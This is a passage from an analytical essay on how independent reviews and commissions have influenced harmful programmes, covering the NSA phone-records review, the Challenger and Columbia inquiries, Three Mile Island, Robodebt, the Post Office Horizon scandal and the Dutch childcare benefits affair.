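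President Obama had announced six days earlier that he would end the programme in its existing form. The Board had briefed him before the speech, so it had more influence than the order of publication suggests. But his own review group had also recommended in December 2013 that the government stop storing the records, and that same month a federal judge had ruled the programme probably unconstitutional. The collection still continued. In January 2015 the Board followed up on its recommendations and pointed out that the administration could still stop the programme at any time without waiting for Congress.

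On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection, which was also the Board's reading of the law. Section 215 expired on 1 June because Congress had passed it with an end date. The next day Congress replaced it with the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection under that section and left the records with the telephone companies, where the government could search them for particular numbers. The NSA stopped collecting in bulk that November. In 2019 it also stopped using the narrower system, after technical faults had led it to receive records it had no right to hold.

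The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the Board's report was instrumental in Congress. It made this argument in a court brief supporting Board members whom President Trump dismissed, so it had a reason to rate the report highly. The claim is still plausible, because members of Congress could not easily test the NSA's assertions about secret investigations, and the Board had read the files. Yet nearly two years passed between the report and the halt, and the expiry date probably mattered more than any document. An operator can ordinarily ignore a report and carry on, but this programme would have stopped unless Congress voted for it, so its defenders had to do the persuading.

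### The removal of the Board's members

In January 2025 President Trump removed two of the Board's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) also lists the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, as fired, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes her departure as already planned. Only one member, a Republican, remained, so the Board had no quorum and could not open or close projects. Its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

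LeBlanc and Felten sued. The Board's governing law does not expressly forbid the president to dismiss members, but in May 2025 a district judge held that the Board's structure and function implied such a limit and that the removals were unlawful. The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the ruling during the appeal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the judges thought the government would probably win because the president can generally dismiss senior officers unless a statute clearly provides otherwise.

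The Supreme Court has since made the members' position harder. ABA Banking Journal's *Supreme Court rejects effort to fire Fed’s Cook* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that the president could dismiss two members of the Federal Trade Commission. On the same day it let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her post while her own case continues, but the law explicitly says that the president may remove governors only "for cause". The Board's members have no such rule to rely on. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that November that Congress had shown it wanted the Board to be independent. He cited its decisions to move the Board out of the Executive Office of the President and to delete the clause under which members served at the president's pleasure.

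Meanwhile the Board's staff have continued to report. In April 2026 they published a study of Section 702, a separate power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Congress had to renew the power that month or let it lapse. The findings were mostly favourable. The FBI was following the latest rules on searches for Americans' data 98.5 per cent of the time, and the number of such searches had dropped from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, welcomes the study as a strong case for renewal.

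By 2026 the president had dismissed the Board's Democratic members, which made the Board's approval less valuable even if it did not affect the study. The figures may well be right, but readers now have less reason to believe that the staff would have published unfavourable ones. In 2014, by contrast, the Board had members from both parties, and the majority told a president of their own party that his programme was illegal.

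### Comparing the three reviews

| Question | Tuskegee panel, 1972 | Morse review, 1992 | Oversight Board, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Associated Press story | Protests in the valley and abroad | Snowden's leak |
| Appointer and payer | The operator's parent department | The operator | President and Senate; public budget |
| Access | The department's records of the study | Bank and Indian data, village visits | Classified records |
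| Power to compel a stop | None | None | None |
| Published? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up | Congress and the survivors' lawyers | None by the review, which had dissolved | The Board itself |
| Result | Study ended within months | Loan ended after nine months; India completed the dam | Bulk collection ended after 22 months |

None of the three reviewers could stop anything. DuVal, the Indian government and Congress took the decisive steps, and each was already under pressure before the reviewers reported. The reviewers contributed findings that were hard to dismiss, because they had seen evidence that outside critics had not.

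The operators also had fairly little to lose by the time they gave in. The Tuskegee study was forty years old and most of its subjects were dead. India had already drawn well over half of the Bank's loan. According to the Board, the phone records had contributed almost nothing to terrorism investigations. Gujarat did have a lot to lose if the dam was stopped, because it badly wanted the water, and the dam survived. This pattern fits the payoff model, although three cases are far too few to test it.

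These case histories also don't show how often reviews lead to a halt. Suppose governments and companies had commissioned 1,000 reviews of harmful programmes. A historian could easily find three that led to a halt whether the total was 30 or 600, so the same case histories could be written if the success rate were 3 per cent or 60 per cent.

The same difficulty applies to the features that the cases share. Publicity, good access and a published report may be just as common among reviews that operators ignored. Checking this requires examining those reviews too, and they are harder to find. The CDC's 1969 panel is the one clear failure here, and people know about it mainly because the study it reviewed became a national scandal three years later.

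## Case histories of commissions that reorganised a programme

The Space Shuttle programme and the American nuclear power industry each continued under changed rules after an accident and a presidential commission. An operator that keeps its programme can later undo the changes, so researchers have to follow such cases for years. The Shuttle case is especially useful because a board examined the same operator again 17 years after the commission.

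### The Rogers Commission

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Within a week President Reagan created the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former secretary of state William Rogers. It reported that June. The physical cause was a joint in one of the solid-fuel booster rockets, where a rubber seal called an O-ring failed to hold back hot gas.

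NASA, the US space agency, and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, already had evidence of a problem with the O-rings. Inspectors had found only one damaged O-ring in this type of joint after the first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was *Challenger*'s last, more than half of the missions had such damage, but nobody had analysed the trend. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. NASA's booster manager had waived a formal launch constraint over O-ring damage six times in a row. The senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about the waivers or the engineers' opposition.

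The commissioners were surprised that no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. The Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 per cent of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another spent 10 per cent. At the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, the head of quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

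The Commission made nine recommendations. It called on NASA to redesign the joint with a National Research Council committee overseeing the work, fly no more often than its resources allowed, and give the Shuttle's programme manager real authority over the space centres. It also called for an independent safety office with "direct authority" throughout the agency. NASA agreed to all nine in its July 1986 report to the president, *Actions to Implement the Recommendations*. The Shuttle stayed on the ground for 32 months and flew again on 29 September 1988.

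The new joint worked. NASA launched the Shuttle another 110 times, and no booster joint failed.

The safety office had a more mixed history. NASA created it, hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it, and planned to increase its safety workforce by about 24 per cent in 1987 and 35 per cent in 1988. At Marshall and Kennedy, NASA moved quality assurance out of the engineering departments. But the office never got direct authority over safety at the space centres. NASA's progress report listed as an achievement a new safety director at each centre, "reporting directly to the Center Director", so the safety staff still answered to the head of the centre whose work they checked.

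Anyone could have seen the difference by comparing the progress report with the recommendation, but nobody was responsible for doing so. The Commission had asked only that NASA report on its own progress after a year, and had then dissolved. By contrast, outsiders checked the booster redesign throughout.

### How the reforms decayed

On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. Foam had hit the Shuttle on many earlier flights, and managers had come to think of these strikes as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

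NASA appointed an investigation board on the day the space shuttle Columbia was lost, and later loosened its control over the board after members of Congress objected. In *Why The Accident Occurred*, Part Two of its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam" that struck the shuttle's wing. It found that three faults from the 1986 Challenger accident had returned: too little concern about unexpected damage, a silent safety programme, and schedule pressure.

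The board traced this back to early 1991, less than three years after the Shuttle's return to flight, when NASA set out to cut the Shuttle budget by three to five per cent a year. It did so partly because of a feeling that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built up too many layers of inspection. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that overspending on the new space station had to come out of the money for human space flight. The Shuttle was the only other large programme in that category, and over a decade its budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power. The Shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. At headquarters, where the Rogers Commission's reforms had put control of the programme, the number of civil servants on the Shuttle fell from 120 to 12.

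In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the Shuttle "mature and reliable" and advised NASA to reduce its safety and quality staff "without reducing safety". NASA's standing Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that this seemed complacent, but NASA's leaders took Kraft's advice. The next year they moved management of the programme from headquarters back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston, where it had been before the *Challenger* accident. Bryan O'Connor, a former astronaut who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that this restored the structure the Rogers Commission had criticised, and he resigned after losing the argument.

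The space station needed regular Shuttle flights, so each launch delay also delayed the station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that budget cuts had left safety staff without the resources, independence or authority to challenge the programme. Their funding and careers depended on managers who were short of money and behind schedule.

Safety inspectors look less necessary after each safe flight, because their salaries appear in every budget and the accidents they prevent do not. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the Shuttle was between 97 and 99 per cent reliable. It flew 87 times without a loss between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. At 99 per cent reliability, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row was about 42 per cent (0.99⁸⁷), and at 98 per cent it was about 17 per cent. The safe flights were therefore weak evidence that the Shuttle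 had become much safer. In September 2001, however, a senior NASA official testified that the risk had fallen by more than a factor of five.

The board worked backwards from an accident, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that the sociologist Diane Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. Vaughan had earlier explained *Challenger* by the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept abnormal results as normal, so her chapter doesn't independently confirm that theory. The staffing figures and the 1996 reversal don't depend on the theory and are enough to establish that the reforms decayed, but it is harder to prove that the decay caused the second accident.

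### Fifteen conditions for flying again

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and wanted 15 in place before the Shuttle flew again, according to Universe Today's *Columbia accident report released*. Most of the others were for the years afterwards, because the board's members had no confidence in "renewed post-accident vigilance", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board wanted an engineering authority outside the Shuttle programme to take responsibility for the technical requirements and decide on any waivers.

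NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised to carry out the recommendations exactly as written. In June 2003 he had appointed an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), led by two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to judge whether NASA did so. On 27 June 2005 the panel announced that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 conditions. NASA had not entirely stopped the fuel tank from shedding debris, strengthened the Shuttle enough to survive being hit, or developed a reliable way to repair damage in orbit.

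The Return to Flight Task Group said the three recommendations were so challenging that NASA could not fully comply, but that this did not mean the Shuttle was unsafe. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the panel thought that progress in reducing debris had made repairs in orbit less urgent. Ice falling from the tank was also a concern, and Spaceflight Now reported that senior managers accepted the risk although engineers could not measure it precisely. The panel could only advise. Michael Griffin, who had succeeded O'Keefe and had a half-built space station that depended on the Shuttle, decided to fly.

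*Discovery* took off on 26 July. About two minutes later, a piece of foam weighing roughly a pound broke away from the tank. It came from a ramp that NASA had considered removing but left in place. The foam missed the Shuttle, but NASA suspended further flights the next day. The new inspection methods revealed two strips of filler sticking out between the heat-resistant tiles on the Shuttle's belly, and an astronaut removed them by hand on a spacewalk. *Discovery* landed safely on 9 August. NASA removed the ramp before the next flight, in July 2006.

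The case for flying without a proven repair method depended on the tank shedding only small pieces, but it shed a large one on the first flight. A more favourable reading is that the conditions improved NASA's ability to see damage, and that the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the damage had been serious.

The panel delivered its final report eight days after the landing. Seven of its 26 members added an annex blaming poor leadership for persistent cultural problems and weaker engineering standards, according to Harwood (2005), in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*. They thought many ordinary engineers had understood the lessons of *Columbia*, and they wrote, in the passage SpaceRef reproduced, that management failings had made the return to flight longer and more expensive than necessary.

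Their complaint is compatible with the panel's scorecard because NASA could meet the organisational condition with a document, a "Detailed Plan for Organizational Change". The Return to Flight Task Group marked that condition as met on 8 June 2005. The debris conditions, by contrast, required working hardware.

The organisation was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against the next launch because of foam on another part of the tank. Griffin overruled them, and they did not appeal because the crew could take refuge on the station. The flight was safe. The objections had at least reached the man in charge, which was an improvement on 1986, when the engineers' objections did not reach the officials who approved the launch. But the administrator could still launch over the objections of his safety chief.

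NASA flew the Shuttle 22 times after *Columbia* without losing another crew, and retired it in 2011. Those flights are too few to show that the second set of reforms worked better than the first. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about one in 68, and at that rate 22 safe flights in a row would happen about 72 per cent of the time.

### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, began with what Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called an unimportant malfunction. A relief valve then stuck open, the operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. Two weeks later President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate, chaired by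 John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its members included a state governor, a trade-union leader and a woman who lived near the plant.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, or Kemeny Commission, reported in October. It blamed people and organisations more than equipment, and severely criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing that it had not put safety first. For example, once the NRC labelled a safety problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, it could license an individual plant without solving the problem.

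The NRC issued no new operating licences for most of the following year, so companies with nearly finished plants had a strong reason to cooperate. In 1980 it published an action plan that covered much of the Kemeny Commission's technical advice. Plant owners had to improve operators' training, correct badly designed control rooms, install better instruments and put an adviser with engineering training on each shift. They also had to prepare emergency plans with local governments for the area within about ten miles of each plant. The NRC extended its practice of stationing inspectors at plants.

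The reform of the NRC itself went less well. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) wanted to replace the five-member body that headed the agency with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five-member body. In 1980 he gave its chairman more power over the staff and in emergencies, and he appointed a temporary committee to monitor nuclear safety. The committee closed the next year. Ten years after the accident, the NRC reviewed the Kemeny Commission's recommendations one by one, but it was reporting on its own work.

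Rejecting the single administrator may have been sensible. One administrator can act faster and is easier to hold responsible, but a president can also control one person more easily than five people from both parties. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, doubts in *TMI Lessons* that the choice mattered, because reorganising an agency leaves its incentives unchanged. This is a good objection to the Kemeny Commission's plan for the NRC, but it applies less well to what the plant owners did.

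### The industry's own inspectors

In 1979 the companies that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They had announced the plan before the Kemeny Commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, so the idea did not come from the Commission. INPO is separate from each operator but belongs to all of them, which makes it less independent than the bodies in the other case histories. Its teams, which include staff from rival plants, visit for a couple of weeks, grade the plant and report in confidence to the owner's chief executive.

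INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, and in its early years some executives ignored it. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s, traced its growing influence largely to pressure from other owners, who knew that another serious accident anywhere might close their own reactors too. INPO's leaders began to show plants' grades at a meeting of all the chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the people whose business he was endangering. The industry's mutual insurer also required its members to belong to INPO and considered the grades when setting premiums.

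INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then bluntly criticised the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to its board. Within months the company's president had resigned and its chief executive had retired early. The plant stayed shut for two years. INPO went to the board, above the managers who had resisted its criticism, only after the regulator had closed the plant.

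American reactors became more reliable in this period. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from several a year around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. New NRC rules, better training and experience all helped, and nobody can say how much INPO contributed. Its inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years. Because INPO keeps its reports secret, the public could not know whether it had given any warning.

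### Does a commission succeed by letting the programme survive?

These reforms may have happened partly because the commissions asked for changes the operators were willing to accept. NASA accepted all nine of the Rogers Commission's recommendations, which ended by urging the government and the nation to keep supporting the agency. Several members of the Kemeny Commission wanted a moratorium on building new reactors, but no version won a majority, and the industry was relieved.

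But operators also refused or weakened advice that posed no threat to the programme. The Shuttle could have flown with a powerful safety office, and reactors could have run under a single administrator. Advice to end a programme can succeed too. The Columbia board urged the country to replace the Shuttle as soon as possible, and in January 2004 President Bush announced that it would retire once the space station was complete. The government ended the Tuskegee study after a panel told it to.

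The kind of change does better at explaining which advice lasted.

| Commission | Technical changes | Changes in who holds power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogers, 1986 | New booster joint; none failed in 110 launches | Safety office created without direct authority; management moved to headquarters, then back in 1996 |
| Columbia board, 2003 | Better inspection; foam still fell on the next flight, and NASA then removed the ramp | Safety and engineering chiefs could object, but the administrator could overrule them |
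| Kemeny, 1979 | Training, control rooms, instruments and emergency plans largely adopted | Single administrator refused; chairman strengthened |

A technical change usually leaves the same people in charge and is expensive to reverse. To bring back the old booster joint, NASA would have had to design, test and build it again, and somebody would have had to sign for the decision. An independent safety office, by contrast, costs money every year, and managers can weaken it by leaving posts empty. In 1996 NASA undid the Rogers Commission's main change to Shuttle management without changing any hardware.

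Timing made this worse. While the Shuttle was grounded, each month without a flight hurt NASA, so it would agree to a great deal to fly again. Once flights resumed, an unfinished reform hurt nobody in particular until the next accident. In the payoff model, the chance of a forced stop was highest just after the accident and then declined, while the burden of keeping up the reform stayed the same. The Columbia board saw the danger, but still required only a plan for reorganisation before the first flight. It could have required the new engineering authority to be at work, with its own budget, before launch.

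The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best counterexample, since it moved some power to outsiders and kept it there. Unlike NASA's safety office, it did not depend on the goodwill of the managers it inspected. A plant owner that wanted to weaken INPO would have had to persuade its competitors, its insurer and a regulator that could close the plant.

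## Reviews of automated decision systems in government

A government computer system that wrongly accuses people of owing money can keep running for years. Each victim sees only one letter, which may look like an ordinary mistake, so an outside reviewer is often the first who could notice the pattern. By contrast, the Shuttle and the damaged reactor stopped operating before any commission met, because everybody could see the accidents.

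In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the British Post Office's Horizon system and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, reviewers examined each system years before the harm stopped. In Los Angeles, in Rotterdam and at the Dutch student-finance agency, change came much sooner, sometimes before the audit had finished.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The law bases these benefits on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office could give the department only the total an employer had reported for a period of work, often a whole year. The department's computer compared this total with what the person had declared. If the person accepted the total or did not reply, the computer spread it evenly over the period and treated the result as their actual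 fortnightly earnings.

Suppose, with simplified benefit rules, that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims A$500 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so she owes nothing. But the computer divides her A$26,000 in earnings by 26 and uses A$1,000 as her income for every fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been A$50, so the department bills her for the A$450 difference in each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. It could also add a 10 per cent fee.

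*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, describes a very similar case. Ms H left her job in November 2010, moved house and claimed unemployment benefit. The tax data recorded her as working all year, so the computer averaged her pay over the year and billed her for A$5,874.53. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. In November 2016 the department mistakenly wrote to her that she did not need to do anything more, and eight days later a debt collector demanded the full sum. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

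Averaging could also favour a person by hiding a real overpayment. The department had good reason to expect wrong answers, because in 2014 its own staff had compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. The figure comes from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the later Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence.

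The scheme was attractive because it was cheap to run. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches found each year, and could ask employers for pay records. The department now expected to handle 783,000 cases in 2016–17 and left people to find their own payslips, some six or seven years old. Ministers expected the scheme to save about A$1 billion.

### What the Ombudsman saw in 2017

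Many people complained after the fully automated version started in September 2016, and in early 2017 the Ombudsman's office investigated on its own initiative. The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot order them. Glenn's staff visited the department, attended several briefings and received key documents, and he thanked the department in his report for its cooperation.

Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" when it made each decision. That is true of the arithmetic, such as dividing A$26,000 by 26, but it doesn't answer the more important question of whether an average is evidence that somebody owes money.

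He was also reassured that about 20 per cent of the people who received a first letter had no debt, a similar share to that under the old manual process. This comparison could not detect the main fault, because anyone who failed to reply got an averaged debt and was counted in the other 80 per cent, whether or not the debt was real. In the department's 2015 trial, about 60 per cent of people did not respond.

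Glenn asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts would be too high or too low, and it said it had not. The 2014 comparison wasn't quite the modelling he had asked about, but he would have learned a lot from it. He suggested that the department check a sizeable sample of debts.

His eight recommendations mostly concerned letters, staff training, help for vulnerable people and the 10 per cent fee. The department accepted all of them and made some real improvements, such as sending first letters by registered post and no longer adding the fee automatically. Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) checked again and reported "significant progress". Judged by its recommendations, the review was a complete success, but the debts were still unlawful.

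### The legal opinion in the file

In 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for the welfare legislation, had advised that averaged debts might not comply with the law. The department's officials met Glenn's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not mention this advice. They then obtained a second opinion from one of the same lawyers, who now accepted averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission later concluded that this opinion was wrong and that an official had pressured the lawyer.

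On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 opinion. But Human Services had separately given the office a 2015 ministerial brief that mentioned changing the law, and the Ombudsman's staff asked about it. On 1 March Social Services sent them both opinions, with a false explanation that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. It withheld the lawyers' original instructions, which would have shown that the 2014 opinion was about the same scheme.

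Glenn therefore had the damaging opinion before he published. He also had a letter in which the head of Social Services assured him, without having checked, that the scheme met legal requirements. Glenn gave the letter substantial weight. His draft report raised questions about the scheme's legality, but the final version left them out. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), he told the Royal Commission that he had still doubted the department's advice and should have referred the department to a tribunal.

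The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's judgement that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good". Both departments cited his report whenever critics attacked the scheme, and officials told a new minister that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's accuracy. Human Services had suspended averaging for people with unfinished reviews in February 2017, and resumed it in August. According to the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, most of the people the scheme targeted became targets after early 2017, and the version that began then included 681,292 reviews.

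Deceit explains only part of this. The officials misled Glenn, but not completely, because he had two contradictory opinions and enough doubt to draft a passage about them. He had neither his own legal advice nor a ruling to set against the department's assurance.

### What stopped averaging

On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn's report appeared, a tribunal decided that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal. Tribunals did not routinely publish decisions at this level, and each decision applied only to the person who had complained, so the department could lose one case after another and keep running the scheme. In 2018 Social Services paid the law firm Clayton Utz for advice on whether averaging was lawful. The firm raised serious problems, and the officials who received the advice left it in draft.

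The Ombudsman's office had a second chance to address legality in early 2019, when it included a section on the subject in a draft follow-up to its earlier report. Renée Leon, who had become secretary of Human Services after the first investigation, told the new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments could affect a case then before the courts. Manthorpe removed the section. The Royal Commission found her assurance misleading, though it did not accuse her of bad faith in her later handling of the legal advice.

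Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court on 4 February 2019 to review her debt, and five days later the department recalculated it. The department wanted to avoid a ruling on averaging, and giving up one debt of a few thousand dollars was much cheaper than defending the whole scheme. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. By then the government's solicitors had advised that Masterton had good prospects of winning, and had recommended consulting the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions.

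Officials took five months to ask the Solicitor-General whether averaging was lawful. He answered on 24 September that it was not, and another barrister advised in October that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato. Leon told the minister about the Solicitor-General's opinion on 29 October. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging, and eight days later it conceded Amato's case by consent. It closed the scheme in June 2020. According to the Royal Commission's report, as excerpted by the campaign group Self Employed Australia in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

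Welfare groups, journalists and public servants had made much the same criticism since 2016, and their work helped Masterton and Amato reach court. But the decisive event was a legal opinion that the government would not have sought without a lawsuit. In the payoff model, the chance of a forced stop rose from low to nearly certain within a few months, and the operator then gave in before a judge ruled on the argument.

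### Finding out who misled whom

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) began after a change of government in 2022, too late to stop the scheme. It could establish facts that the Ombudsman had not, because it questioned officials in public and read their emails. Human Services had hired the accountancy firm PwC in 2017 to help fix the scheme. The Royal Commission found that PwC had nearly finished a critical report, which the department paid for but never received. It concluded that the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, had decided that the report should not be delivered.

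It referred six people to Australia's new anti-corruption body, which declined to act, then reconsidered after complaints. In the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a deputy commissioner found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and made a similar finding against Mark Withnell of Human Services for misleading Social Services officials in 2015. The deputy commissioner found that the other four, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The investigators asked PwC for any instruction not to complete the report, but the documents it produced contained none. The investigators lacked the admissible evidence to prosecute Wilson or Withnell.

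The two bodies applied different tests, so their conclusions are compatible on most points. They disagree more directly about Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official. The Royal Commission found that she took part in misleading the Ombudsman, but the later investigation cleared her. The number of officials who took part is therefore uncertain, but both inquiries concluded that a senior official misled the Ombudsman on purpose.

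The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on public servants to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and a further power for the Ombudsman to obtain information, modelled on the Auditor-General's. It also asked the government to consider a body that could audit automated decisions. A Senate committee examined a bill on the first two points, as described in Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*. By March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission regarded the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman as implemented. A duty to assist would have made the officials' conduct in 2017 easier to punish, but it is less clear that it would have changed Glenn's report, since he believed he was getting cooperation.

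### Horizon and Second Sight

The government-owned British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Independent sub-postmasters ran most branches. The Post Office held them responsible for any money that Horizon recorded as missing, and it could prosecute them itself. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office had brought most of these cases.

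In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament led by James Arbuthnot, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to investigate the sub-postmasters' complaints. In an interim report published in July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. The Post Office emphasized that finding, but the report also disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches.

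The disclosure led a barrister, Simon Clarke, to advise the Post Office a week after the interim report not to use Gareth Jenkins as a witness again. Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, had given evidence for the prosecution in several cases without mentioning faults he knew about, and Clarke advised that this had broken his duty to the court. Horizon prosecutions largely stopped after 2013. The Post Office did not give Clarke's advice to people who had already been convicted until 2020.

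Second Sight therefore probably helped end the prosecutions. It did much less for people who had already gone to prison or lost their savings. About 150 people applied to a mediation scheme, and the firm investigated individual cases for it. As the firm's questions became more awkward, the Post Office refused to give it the full prosecution files and other records, including emails about whether Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In March 2015 the Post Office ended the firm's contract and closed the committee that supervised the scheme.

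In its last general report, that April, Second Sight said that Horizon was not fit for purpose in some branches and that the Post Office had often started legal proceedings without finding out why money was missing. The Post Office rejected the criticism. It had hired the reviewers, could dismiss them and controlled the files, so nothing obliged it to accept their findings.

When Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and 554 others sued the Post Office, the High Court made it hand over Fujitsu's log of known errors, which its lawyers had resisted disclosing. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults in the system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had settled a few days earlier for £57.75 million, most of which went to the claimants' legal and funding costs.

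The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Most of the others stood until 2024, when Parliament quashed them by statute after a television drama had drawn national attention to the scandal. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early system could make errors, while the company maintained that its data were always accurate. He also wrote that at least 13 people might have killed themselves as a result. By then the Post Office's accusations had stopped, but it was still using a later version of Horizon.

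### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For years, it could demand a whole year's allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or an unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a computer model to pick out risky applications, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model was only part of the problem, as a fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

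The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, examined one of these groups, 232 families who had used the same agency. In August 2017 he reported that the tax authority had treated them unfairly, and he called for apologies and compensation. His finding was correct, but it covered only one of many investigations, and he could not compel payment.

That March, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, had gone further and advised that the authority had acted wrongly towards these families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and her memo became public only in late 2020.

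Appealing to the courts did not help either. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, had long held that the law required parents to repay everything, and it reversed that position in October 2019. By then a lawyer for the families, two journalists and two members of parliament had been publicising the affair for some time. In November an advisory committee recommended compensation, and the first payments followed. In February 2020 the tax authority shut down a database it had used as a fraud blacklist.

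The harshest practices had already ended when a parliamentary committee held hearings in November 2020. In December the committee reported that officials, ministers, parliament and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. An election was already due two months later, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, kept his job after it.

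The parliamentary committee had much more influence on redress than the Ombudsman, but the comparison is a little unfair to him because few people had heard of the affair when he reported. The committee reported to a parliament that could bring the government down, at a time when most of the country was angry about the affair.

### Audits that change soon followed

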